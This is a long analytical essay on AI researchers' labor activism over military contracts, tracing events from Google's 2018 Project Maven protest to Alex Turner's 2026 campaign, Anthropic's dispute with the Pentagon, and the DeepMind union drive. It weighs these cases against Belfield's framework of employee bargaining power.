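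Turner gives an unusually detailed first-person account of why a safety researcher might reject labor tactics. In January 2026, after Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the department. He soon set out to stop a Pentagon contract as well. He considered a petition, sit-ins, strikes and mass resignations, and judged that none would work. Google had already ignored a large petition about the immigration agencies, and he assumed that its executives had learned to resist such methods. He guessed that the company could withstand losing a hundred engineers but not a few stars, and perhaps not even one.

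Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as his star. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition, which he addressed to Dean to show Dean he had support. He found many of the signers by noting who had reacted with a heart to his messages on an internal channel. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military use and for a review body that Dean would oversee. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. But in April, Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose".

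Turner's reasons were about what would work, and they fit 2026 better than 2018, when a petition had just helped end a contract. He may also have underrated the earlier protests, since he quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years before.

### A different view of military AI

The Maven signers wanted Google to stay out of "the business of war". In the same year, people in AI safety were debating whether and how to talk to the military about AI. At an effective altruism conference, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Jade Leung discussed whether their community should actively engage with the national security and defense parts of the US government (Leung and Baum 2018, *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*). Leung also argued that companies should lead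 on AI governance.

The main argument against warning officials that AI could take over the world was that they might decide they needed to build it first. Baum doubted this, because officials had already seen the idea in the news and mostly dismissed it. He preferred a message that was hard to misuse, such as "avoid harmful unintended consequences". He liked to begin with nuclear weapons, because nobody wants unpredictable software controlling them and nuclear planners are used to thinking about unlikely disasters. He pointed out that the new American stealth bomber would be able to fly without a crew, but the military expected to keep a person aboard whenever the plane carried a nuclear weapon.

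Leung was more worried. She said that people's views depended largely on two questions:

- whether security agencies were competent enough to build or seize powerful AI;
- whether they could take in a warning about long-term risk without hearing it as advice on how to gain a military advantage.

She thought the agencies were more competent than many people assumed, and she knew of no case in which they had absorbed such a warning. She also doubted that her community could pick the right officials to tell, or that a message would stay intact as it was passed up the hierarchy. She did not rule out contact, but she urged much more caution than Baum did.

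Leung and Baum did not mention Maven when they discussed the military. Leung's fears could have supported the petition, since an agency that treats every advance as a weapon is a bad customer for the best AI engineers. But she and Baum were asking what experts should tell officials, which a petition to a company does not address. Baum also stressed getting to know people in the security world over time, which would have been harder for someone who had publicly campaigned against their contracts.

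A few months later, Open Philanthropy paid for a large version of Baum's approach. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years, nearly twice what it had given OpenAI, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Georgetown said in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that the center would provide nonpartisan analysis and advice. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. His founding team included people who had worked at the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, along with Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board.

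Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding the center in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It believed that security officials were too concerned with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. A race for superiority could also make war more likely, for example if a country felt it had to use a weapon before losing it. Good advice might help officials see this. Open Philanthropy also thought the grant carried a risk that the center would attract regulation too early. It gave the center almost $47 million more in 2021.

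The Maven signers and the center's founders both distrusted a Pentagon that simply wanted better technology than its rivals. The signers tried to withhold their company's work, while the founders tried to change what officials believed. The center depended on officials' trust, so it could hardly have joined a campaign against their contracts. The founders' plan also assumed that the military would use AI, which many of the signers would not have accepted.

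### The campaigns safety researchers did join

On April 4, 2018, the day the Maven letter became public, more than fifty AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) over its new research center with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The center was reportedly going to develop autonomous weapons. The organizer, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST about the center since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*. He had heard that the center was working on four such weapons, including a submarine.

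The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) lists all the signers, who included Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Lucy Suchman. Suchman helped write the academics' letter on Maven a month later. Some people therefore worked with both communities on the issue of weapons.

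The president made the promise within days, and the researchers ended the boycott on April 9. It is unclear how much the boycott achieved, since KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons, and it did not agree to close the center or stop working with Hanwha. Still, this was the closest the safety side came to a strike. The signers acted together, withheld their own work, and said what KAIST had to do before they would resume it. None of them worked for KAIST, so they risked collaborations rather than their jobs.

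The Future of Life Institute followed in July with a public pledge, announced at a large AI conference in Stockholm. More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then, and the total later passed 5,200. In the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons and called on governments to pass laws against them. DeepMind signed as an organization, and Demis Hassabis and Dean signed as individuals.

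The institute said that the pledge did not cover "today's drones, which are under human control" (Conn 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*), so someone could sign it and still help build Maven. Hardly any signer was being asked to make the kind of weapon the pledge forbade, whereas the Maven letter concerned a contract already under way.

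Belfield, writing from a center for the study of existential risk, treats the protests and the campaigns against autonomous weapons equally, as forms of activism. He suggests that AI researchers can exert influence by bargaining as employees and by persuading officials as experts. Experts have the most influence when an issue is new, uncertain and technical, when they can reach decision-makers early, and when they agree among themselves. In his view, they had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda but had not won a ban. He also wanted workplace organizers to get more training and support. His study is evidence that people can worry about extinction without disliking labor politics.

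### What a pledge can do

Signing a pledge is a promise about one's own conduct, unlike bargaining, in which workers demand something of their employer and try to pressure it into agreeing. A company could therefore sign the weapons pledge alongside its staff, because nobody was asking it for a concession. Relying on signers' promises also made the pledge hard to enforce. Nobody had the job of checking whether signers kept it, and the text did not define "support" or specify what signers should do if their employer took on such work.

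Google's Pentagon contract tested the pledge in 2026. According to a news report quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), the contract says that nobody should use Google's AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner argues that signers who worked at Google had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer held to it, or quit.

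A signer could reply that the contract discourages the weapons the pledge describes, and that selling a general model is different from supporting a weapon. Turner answers that the contract's "should not" is not binding and that Google will not learn what the Pentagon does with the model. The second point is more damaging, because a company cannot keep a promise about uses it does not know about. If employees had won the same promise in a labor contract, they could at least have filed a grievance.

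By August 2026 Dean had left Google, and Hassabis was no longer DeepMind's chief executive. Google said Hassabis was taking on a wider role in science and long-term strategy, according to Fortune (2026). Two outside observers speculated to The Verge that the Pentagon contract might have contributed to Dean's departure.

### Whether quiet access served the companies

Many people in the AI ethics community came to think that the safety community's approach had mostly helped the labs. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the criticism as it stood in 2023. Critics argued that talk of existential risk attracts recruits by making a company's work sound important, and attracts investors by suggesting that AI will be enormously powerful. They said it can also steer regulation in directions that suit the leading companies. They added that some companies had fired people for raising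 concerns about present harms and then invested heavily in alignment.

Many safety researchers felt that their critics dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. They compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, and they resented the charge that their concerns were rooted in racism or eugenics. Their claims about the risk could also be true even if they were useful to companies. Some ethics researchers asked only that safety researchers acknowledge the benefit to companies, which they could do without changing their minds about extinction.

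Transformer credits safety researchers' quiet approach with winning computing power for alignment research inside the labs. In government, it credits the approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. The protesters also lost a gain of their own in 2025, when Google dropped its ban on weapons work.

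The critics' claims about effects are better supported than their claims about motives. A company benefits from a respected safety team whether or not its members mean to help sell the product. Some safety campaigners now say much the same and speak of "safetywashing", a charge similar to Meredith Whittaker's earlier one of "ethics-washing". De Simone complains that people in AI safety still see some labs as good guys, even though all the labs are in the same race.

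### The turn to public campaigning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That statement has more than 134,000 signatures. Unlike the weapons pledge, both called for the labs to give up work they wanted to do.

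PauseAI organized demonstrations, and in 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside DeepMind's London offices. He had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore and thought a company would respond only to someone who came every day and was "actually being annoying". In March 2026 he organized a protest outside Anthropic that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, explained such small crowds by saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

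The writer Anton Leicht argues against trying to build any popular movement. He thinks the safety community's main assets are its credibility as a group of experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could damage both. He expects extinction risk to drop off the agenda of any coalition built on issues that draw crowds, such as data centers and child safety. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, also fears that passionate but badly informed allies would take over.

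Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever has organized. The public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, according to a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, so the subject may need a coalition to get any attention from legislators. Leicht and McCoy agree that most people care more about other things, but Leicht concludes that experts should keep control of the message, while McCoy concludes that they should share it.

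The argument over whether to build a mass movement grew more heated after April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Opponents of a mass movement had warned that organizations could not control everyone who took up their cause. Supporters replied that organized politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism had not led to comparable attacks on oil executives.

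Some advocates want the safety movement to ally with workers. In 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* proposed that campaigners link insiders' warnings about extinction to the Hollywood writers' strike, wrongful arrests caused by face recognition, and walkouts by technology workers. It cited Maven as an example of a walkout, although the Google employees had relied on a petition, resignations and leaks.

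In May 2026, after Google signed its Pentagon contract, DeepMind employees were trying to form a union over the company's military work. One employee hoped the union would help DeepMind's leaders "grow a spine". The employees were also considering "research strikes", which would mean stopping work on important products such as the Gemini assistant, according to Fortune (2026).

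## What gives AI workers leverage

A DeepMind researcher who hoped a union would restore employees' influence told Fortune in May 2026 that their leverage had never been very direct. The researcher said employees had pointed out problems and made "the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that Google dropped some of them.

Labor scholars similarly define bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side if it refuses an agreement, and to withstand the harm of refusing one yourself. Suppose an engineer threatens to quit over a contract. If she could find an equally good job in a week and her employer would need six months to replace her, the employer has more to lose. If the company has just laid off 200 people with her skills, her threat gives her almost no leverage.

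### Belfield's two kinds of influence

In early 2020 Belfield used this definition to explain why AI workers had won several disputes and to ask whether they would keep winning. He took five conditions from research on unions and judged how each applied to AI workers:

1. **The company's products.** An online service needs constant upkeep, so a company cannot sit out a dispute by selling what it has in stock. Companies that serve the public also have more to fear from bad publicity than companies with a few large clients.
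2. **The structure of bargaining.** Few technology workers had a union, and many had signed nondisclosure agreements that kept them quiet even after they left.
3. **How the company does its work.** A lab relies on highly skilled people who are hard to replace, and it cannot continue with a skeleton crew.
4. **The economy.** Companies wanted more AI specialists than they could find. Even newcomers to the industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.
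5. **Commitment to collective action.** Enough AI workers had organized or resigned to make further threats believable.

Only the structure of bargaining clearly favored employers. Belfield thought the future depended mainly on how scarce AI talent remained and how united AI workers stayed.

It was unclear how scarce the talent was, with estimates of the number of specialists ranging from 22,400 to 300,000. Universities were training more, and the British government was paying for 1,000 doctorates, though a doctorate takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States. More researchers would weaken each one's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. Belfield also warned that companies might need fewer rare skills if they moved from research to applying known methods.

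Most AI researchers in 2020 had attended the same few conferences and shared a sense of responsibility for their field, but they might become less cohesive if many more people joined. University courses in AI ethics might still make the newcomers more willing to protest, and each successful campaign made organizing seem more normal.

Belfield also analyzed AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what policy should follow. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists played this role in the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. According to the research he used, such experts benefit when they have early access to decision-makers, agree with each other, have respected data, and pursue goals that fit the norms of existing institutions. It also helps if the issue is prominent but still uncertain.

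He thought AI researchers met most of these conditions, but he saw weak points. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had no data on harm because nobody had yet deployed the weapons, while fairness researchers could cite measured error rates. He also expected the subject to become more political and the terms of debate to become harder to change, and he thought researchers who favored working with the military might be the more united group.

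Influence that comes from expertise ends when the people in charge stop listening. Workers who are hard to replace can still cause trouble at that point, so they can lose one kind of influence and keep the other.

### What researchers said they would do

The best evidence on how many researchers were willing to take such action comes from a survey in September and October 2019, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 percent) answered at least some of the questions. Allan Dafoe's Oxford center helped run the survey, so people on the safety side were studying worker protest even if they were not organizing it.

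Fifty-nine percent of survey respondents supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, 9 percent opposed it, and the rest did not take a side. They were asked after the decision, and most did not work at Google, but the results suggest that the Maven signers had many sympathizers in their profession.

The next questions in the survey were about military work in general. Each respondent considered two of three uses of AI and said whether other researchers in their country should work on them. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics.

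Anyone who opposed a use, strongly or somewhat, also said what they would do if their own organization took it up. Among opponents of work on autonomous weapons, 42 percent would resign or threaten to. Zhang and colleagues put this at 31 percent of all respondents. The two figures fit together if about 74 percent opposed the work:

0.74 (share opposed) × 0.42 (share of opponents who would resign or threaten to) ≈ 0.31

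About 16 percent therefore opposed it only somewhat. The calculation counts everyone else as unwilling to resign, which seems reasonable.

Quieter responses were more popular. Three-quarters of the opponents said they would avoid working on the weapons themselves, and majorities would complain to a superior or sign a petition. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online.

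Respondents said what they would do about a hypothetical project. Threatening to resign is also much easier than resigning, and the survey combined the two. Academics were more likely to reply than other researchers, and they can promise to quit over weapons work with little risk of having to, because universities are unlikely to start any. If 31 percent of a lab's researchers had actually left, few companies could have ignored them.

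The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that many researchers cared about the concerns of both the AI ethics and AI safety communities. The five problems that respondents rated highest for the next decade included bias in criminal justice, mass surveillance, and failures of critical AI systems. Sixty-eight percent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, although the survey's broad definition of safety included making systems more robust. Zhang and colleagues did not sort respondents into the two communities, so the survey cannot show which was readier to protest.

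The researchers working in the United States trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest less than the American public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average rating was 0.73, compared with 1.56 among Americans in a 2018 survey. The public could therefore see a campaign as unpatriotic even if it seemed moderate to people in the lab.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had funded, surveyed AI professionals in the United States about working with the Pentagon. According to Zhang and colleagues, these professionals also objected more to battlefield uses than to other military work. The Georgetown report's title quotes two descriptions of that work, "cool projects" and "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine". Both surveys suggest that a campaign will attract more support by opposing a particular use than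 by opposing the military as a customer.

### From protest to labor organizing

Belfield's fifth condition can change with experience. People who have organized one protest know whom to call for the next, but they may also be tired, frightened, or no longer at the company.

"Unlikely Organizers", an article by JS Tan, Natalia Luka and Emily Mazo in the *ILR Review*, examines why American tech workers were organizing, although scholars had long considered them poor prospects for the labor movement. According to Sum and colleagues, the article found that taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicts that tech workers will go on to labor organizing.

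Google's history makes it plausible that protest leads to organizing. Employees who had protested over contracts and harassment met resistance from management, and some of them then founded a union. But protest could predict organizing without causing it, since people who are willing to quarrel with management may be more likely to do both.

MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) reports that the number of collective actions in the industry fell in 2021. Tan and Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya, who help run an archive of such actions, attributed the fall to a change in the kind of action workers were taking. Petitions and walkouts can become less frequent while workers do the slower work of building a union.

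*Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), based on interviews with 29 tech workers who had taken part in collective action, found that the most common risks included retaliation, conflict with coworkers and emotional burnout. High pay rarely makes up for all three, and it gives workers more to lose. Only 3.7 percent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 percent of workers in other industries, according to official figures cited in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

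### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the government fought over the kind of limits that tech workers had demanded in 2018. Unlike the Maven signers, Anthropic was willing to sell AI to the Pentagon and was already doing so. Its models reached classified users through Maven, which Palantir had taken over from Google. But Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use.

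Much of the surveillance that worried Anthropic was legal. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and habits from data brokers, and AI can combine them into a profile of each person. In a leaked memo quoted by Lovely, chief executive Dario Amodei told employees that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei found this "very suspicious" because the phrase exactly matched the use Anthropic feared most.

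Anthropic refused, and in late February the Trump administration ordered all government agencies to stop using its products, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. The Pentagon also named the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court, but by May the two sides were reportedly seeking a settlement, partly because the hacking abilities of its Mythos model had made the government more dependent on the company.

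Management made this decision, so it is little evidence of workers' power. It does show what safety-minded people could do when they ran a company rather than advised one. They kept their limits on surveillance and weapons even though it meant losing a large customer, which Google's management was unwilling to do in the same months.

OpenAI had publicly said it supported Anthropic's limits, but it soon signed its own agreement allowing "all lawful use". Employees protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reports that Sam Altman apologized for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott supports Belfield's point about companies that serve the public. But OpenAI kept the contract, and outsiders have seen only part of its terms.

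Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a joint letter opposing the use of their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". A common objection to protest in 2018 was that a competitor would take the work, as one did with Maven. A joint letter from employees of competing companies is one answer, because a customer cannot easily go elsewhere if workers at every supplier refuse. But two companies were too few, and the Pentagon later announced agreements with seven: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the AI developer Reflection.

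The letter combined surveillance, a typical concern of the AI ethics community, with a concern that safety campaigners had raised since 2015. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher in the safety community, took part in the protest. When his petition and private lobbying at DeepMind failed, he publicly attacked the deal while still working there, writing that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this" and calling the terms "shameful".

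### Google's classified contract

Google's April 2026 contract with the Pentagon covers the use of Gemini models on classified networks. It discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but gives Google no veto. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract had at least seemed to offer a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

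Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher. These numbers equal 0.7 and 1.1 percent of the 88,000 employees Google had in 2018, but the true shares are smaller because the company has grown since then. About 5 percent had signed the Maven letter.

Google did not reverse course, and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would keep doing so. The table compares the two disputes on Belfield's five conditions.

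| Condition | Google and Maven, 2018 | Google's classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Custom software, still unfinished | General models, already built |
| Structure of bargaining | No recognized union, but open internal forums | No recognized union, and fewer forums |
| How the company works | Relied on skilled engineers | Still relies on top researchers; automation threatens other jobs |
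| The economy | Strong demand for staff | Layoffs and cost-cutting, but fierce competition for a few researchers |
| Commitment | About 4,000 signers and a dozen resignations | 600 to 1,000 signers and at least three public resignations |

The most important difference between 2018 and 2026 may be the product. In 2018 the Pentagon needed Google's engineers to finish and maintain a tool for analyzing drone video. In 2026 it was buying access to models that Google had already trained for general use. Belfield's argument relied on AI products being hard to stockpile, but a trained model is close to a stockpile. If every researcher at DeepMind had stopped work in May, the Pentagon could have kept using Gemini for some time, though the model would have fallen behind its competitors.

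Researchers are also further removed from how their work is used. One told Nolan that "things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways" to harm people. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning for doctors and students also improves it for the military, and cannot refuse to do only the military part of that work.

Belfield was right that the supply of workers would matter, but the effect has differed between tech workers in general and a few leading researchers. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might even replace engineers. The leading researchers gained leverage. Lovely writes of pay packages worth billions of dollars, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind, anxious about losing people, has not laid anyone off in years. These researchers' signatures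 count the same as anyone else's on a petition, although a company may fear losing a handful of them more than hundreds of other workers.

Cohesion had weakened too, partly because Google had closed many of the forums where news of Maven had spread. Employees also had reason to fear for their jobs, since the company had fired 50 people in 2024 after protests over its cloud contract with Israel.

Belfield's five conditions mostly concern what a company loses by refusing its workers' demands and leave out what it loses by agreeing to them. Ending Maven lost Google about $10 million a year and some goodwill at the Pentagon. In 2026, the government had just shown through its treatment of Anthropic that it would punish an AI company for insisting on limits. Google could also see that its main competitors were accepting the Pentagon's terms, so refusing would leave it exposed, while accepting would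 not make it stand out. Employees would have needed much more leverage than in 2018 to get the same result.

In an appendix, Belfield described decisions about military AI as needing the agreement of the government, management and employees. He suggested that the government and managers had not expected employees to matter. But employees never had a formal veto. Their agreement mattered in 2018 because management feared the consequences of a dispute with them, and it mattered less once the government had made management more afraid of siding with them.

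### The DeepMind union drive

Some DeepMind employees concluded that they needed an organization that would outlast a petition. News reports in May said that DeepMind's British staff had voted to unionize, but only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind had voted, and 98 percent of them backed asking Google to recognize the union. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes their demands:

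- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of Google's promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds.

On May 5 the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognize them for at least 1,000 staff tied to the London office. Google declined on May 20 but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognize a union.

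By December the employees as a whole had still not voted. In a December 1 article sympathetic to the union, Steinhorn writes that an election covering 1,200 people in London was coming soon. The organizers hoped that more than half the office would take part and that most of those would vote yes. The 98 percent result in May does not predict the outcome, because those voters were already union members.

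Winning recognition would give the union less than its supporters want. The UK government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* says that a union can obtain a legal right to bargain over "pay, hours and holidays". None of the four demands covers any of these subjects. Google referred to the same subjects in May, when it told the AFP news agency that it had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Organizers told Steinhorn that the company's lawyers now say employees may not bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on.

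British law therefore leaves employees with much the same problem as American law, which does not make a company bargain over its choice of customers. Google could agree to discuss more than the law requires, and it might accept a personal right to refuse military work more readily than a ban on military customers. But individual refusals would not stop the Pentagon from using a general-purpose model.

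The union could still put pressure on Google in other ways. It would have offices, lawyers and a membership list that Google could not shut down the way it had shut down mailing lists. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests that the union could cause public relations problems for the company. It also mentions that Google could push back by slowing its investment in Britain.

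A larger group of Google's British staff gained a more limited concession in November. The company agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 employees, including those at YouTube. According to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, a summary of a Guardian report, Google said it was complying with a new employment law. The agreement gives Prospect a chance to recruit but no right to bargain, and it excludes DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected. Prospect mentioned pay, flexible work and the introduction of AI, which are closer than military contracts to the issues British law lets unions negotiate.

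### Resignations and the ban on criticism

Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over Google's military work that autumn. Liguori's own work was far from weapons. She had used machine learning to help electrical grids carry power more efficiently. She had also spent a year organizing. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she helped run a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February, and that she used sick leave and vacation to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April. She came to think that petitions were not enough and that "we should have gone on strike this year".

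Their resignations revealed a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that barred employees from criticizing Google for the rest of their lives. Belfield had listed restrictive agreements among the things that weakened AI workers' leverage, because a threat to quit is less powerful if the person leaving has to keep quiet.

Kirsch said he had objected to the clause in a formal internal disclosure in September and nothing had changed. On October 21 he published it, and Liguori described it to the BBC. On October 30 a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google then said its contracts for new employees no longer restricted criticism after they left, but it did not change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Steinhorn later reported that Google was looking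 to amend existing contracts too.

The timing suggests that publicity won in nine days a concession that a private complaint had failed to win in a month. OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism in 2024 after similar publicity. Both companies gave up little, since a company can survive criticism from former employees, and British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure about wrongdoing. But one current employee thought that even an unenforceable clause could "basically intimidate people", so removing the clause may make later protests easier.

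Liguori and Turner could oppose one contract together without agreeing on the greatest danger from AI. Liguori did not share the fear behind many other resignations of 2026, that a future AI might turn against humanity. She told the news program Democracy Now! that the danger came from people who chose to use AI without limits, and she thought talk of "rogue" models excused executives from responsibility. Turner had spent his career on alignment and resigned over the same company's military work.

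A current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers seemed more worried about extinction than about military contracts, and that this worry might start a separate union movement. The employee also said that some people at Anthropic were interested in organizing, although staff there trusted their chief executive more than staff at other companies trusted theirs. Some staff there worried about corporate governance changes that would concentrate power. This is one person's impression of other companies, but it suggests how safety researchers could come to labor politics for their own reasons.

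### Strikes and automation

DeepMind's organizers have discussed "research strikes" in which participants would keep making minor updates to Gemini to avoid detection, according to a Guardian report quoted by Lovely. Secrecy would protect the strikers but make bargaining difficult. Managers who do not know about a strike cannot end it by making a concession, and may conclude that the research is going badly. To win anything, the strikers would eventually have to tell the company what they were doing, and the company could then try to find them.

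An open strike would hurt the companies more. Liguori argues that they "cannot afford strikes" because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need constant maintenance. A short strike would probably not stop the Pentagon or anyone else from using an existing model. It would do more damage by delaying the next model, especially if rival labs kept working. Competition would then make each lab more vulnerable to its own staff, although safety researchers had often cited it as a reason why protest was futile.

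Experienced researchers are few, and a lab that lost many of them at once would have trouble replacing them before its competitors moved ahead. Steinhorn suggests that labs could hardly train replacements because the models change too quickly, but this probably goes too far, since labs regularly hire people from one another.

This leverage may not last. Lovely argues that AI workers are close to the peak of their power because they are trying to build systems that can do AI research. If they succeed, companies will be able to replace their most expensive employees with computer chips. The researchers at DeepMind made a similar argument to Steinhorn, saying they should unionize before companies declare them replaceable. Belfield had worried that universities would train too many AI researchers, but he did not consider that the researchers' own products might compete with them.

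Lovely thinks researchers can still influence whether their company signs a contract with the Pentagon, but he does not expect them to stop the company from automating their work, which is what the labs want most. A military contract is a small part of a lab's business, whereas automated research would raise the value of everything else the lab does. Management would therefore have far more reason to resist workers' demands about automation, and each advance would make the lab less dependent on their labor.
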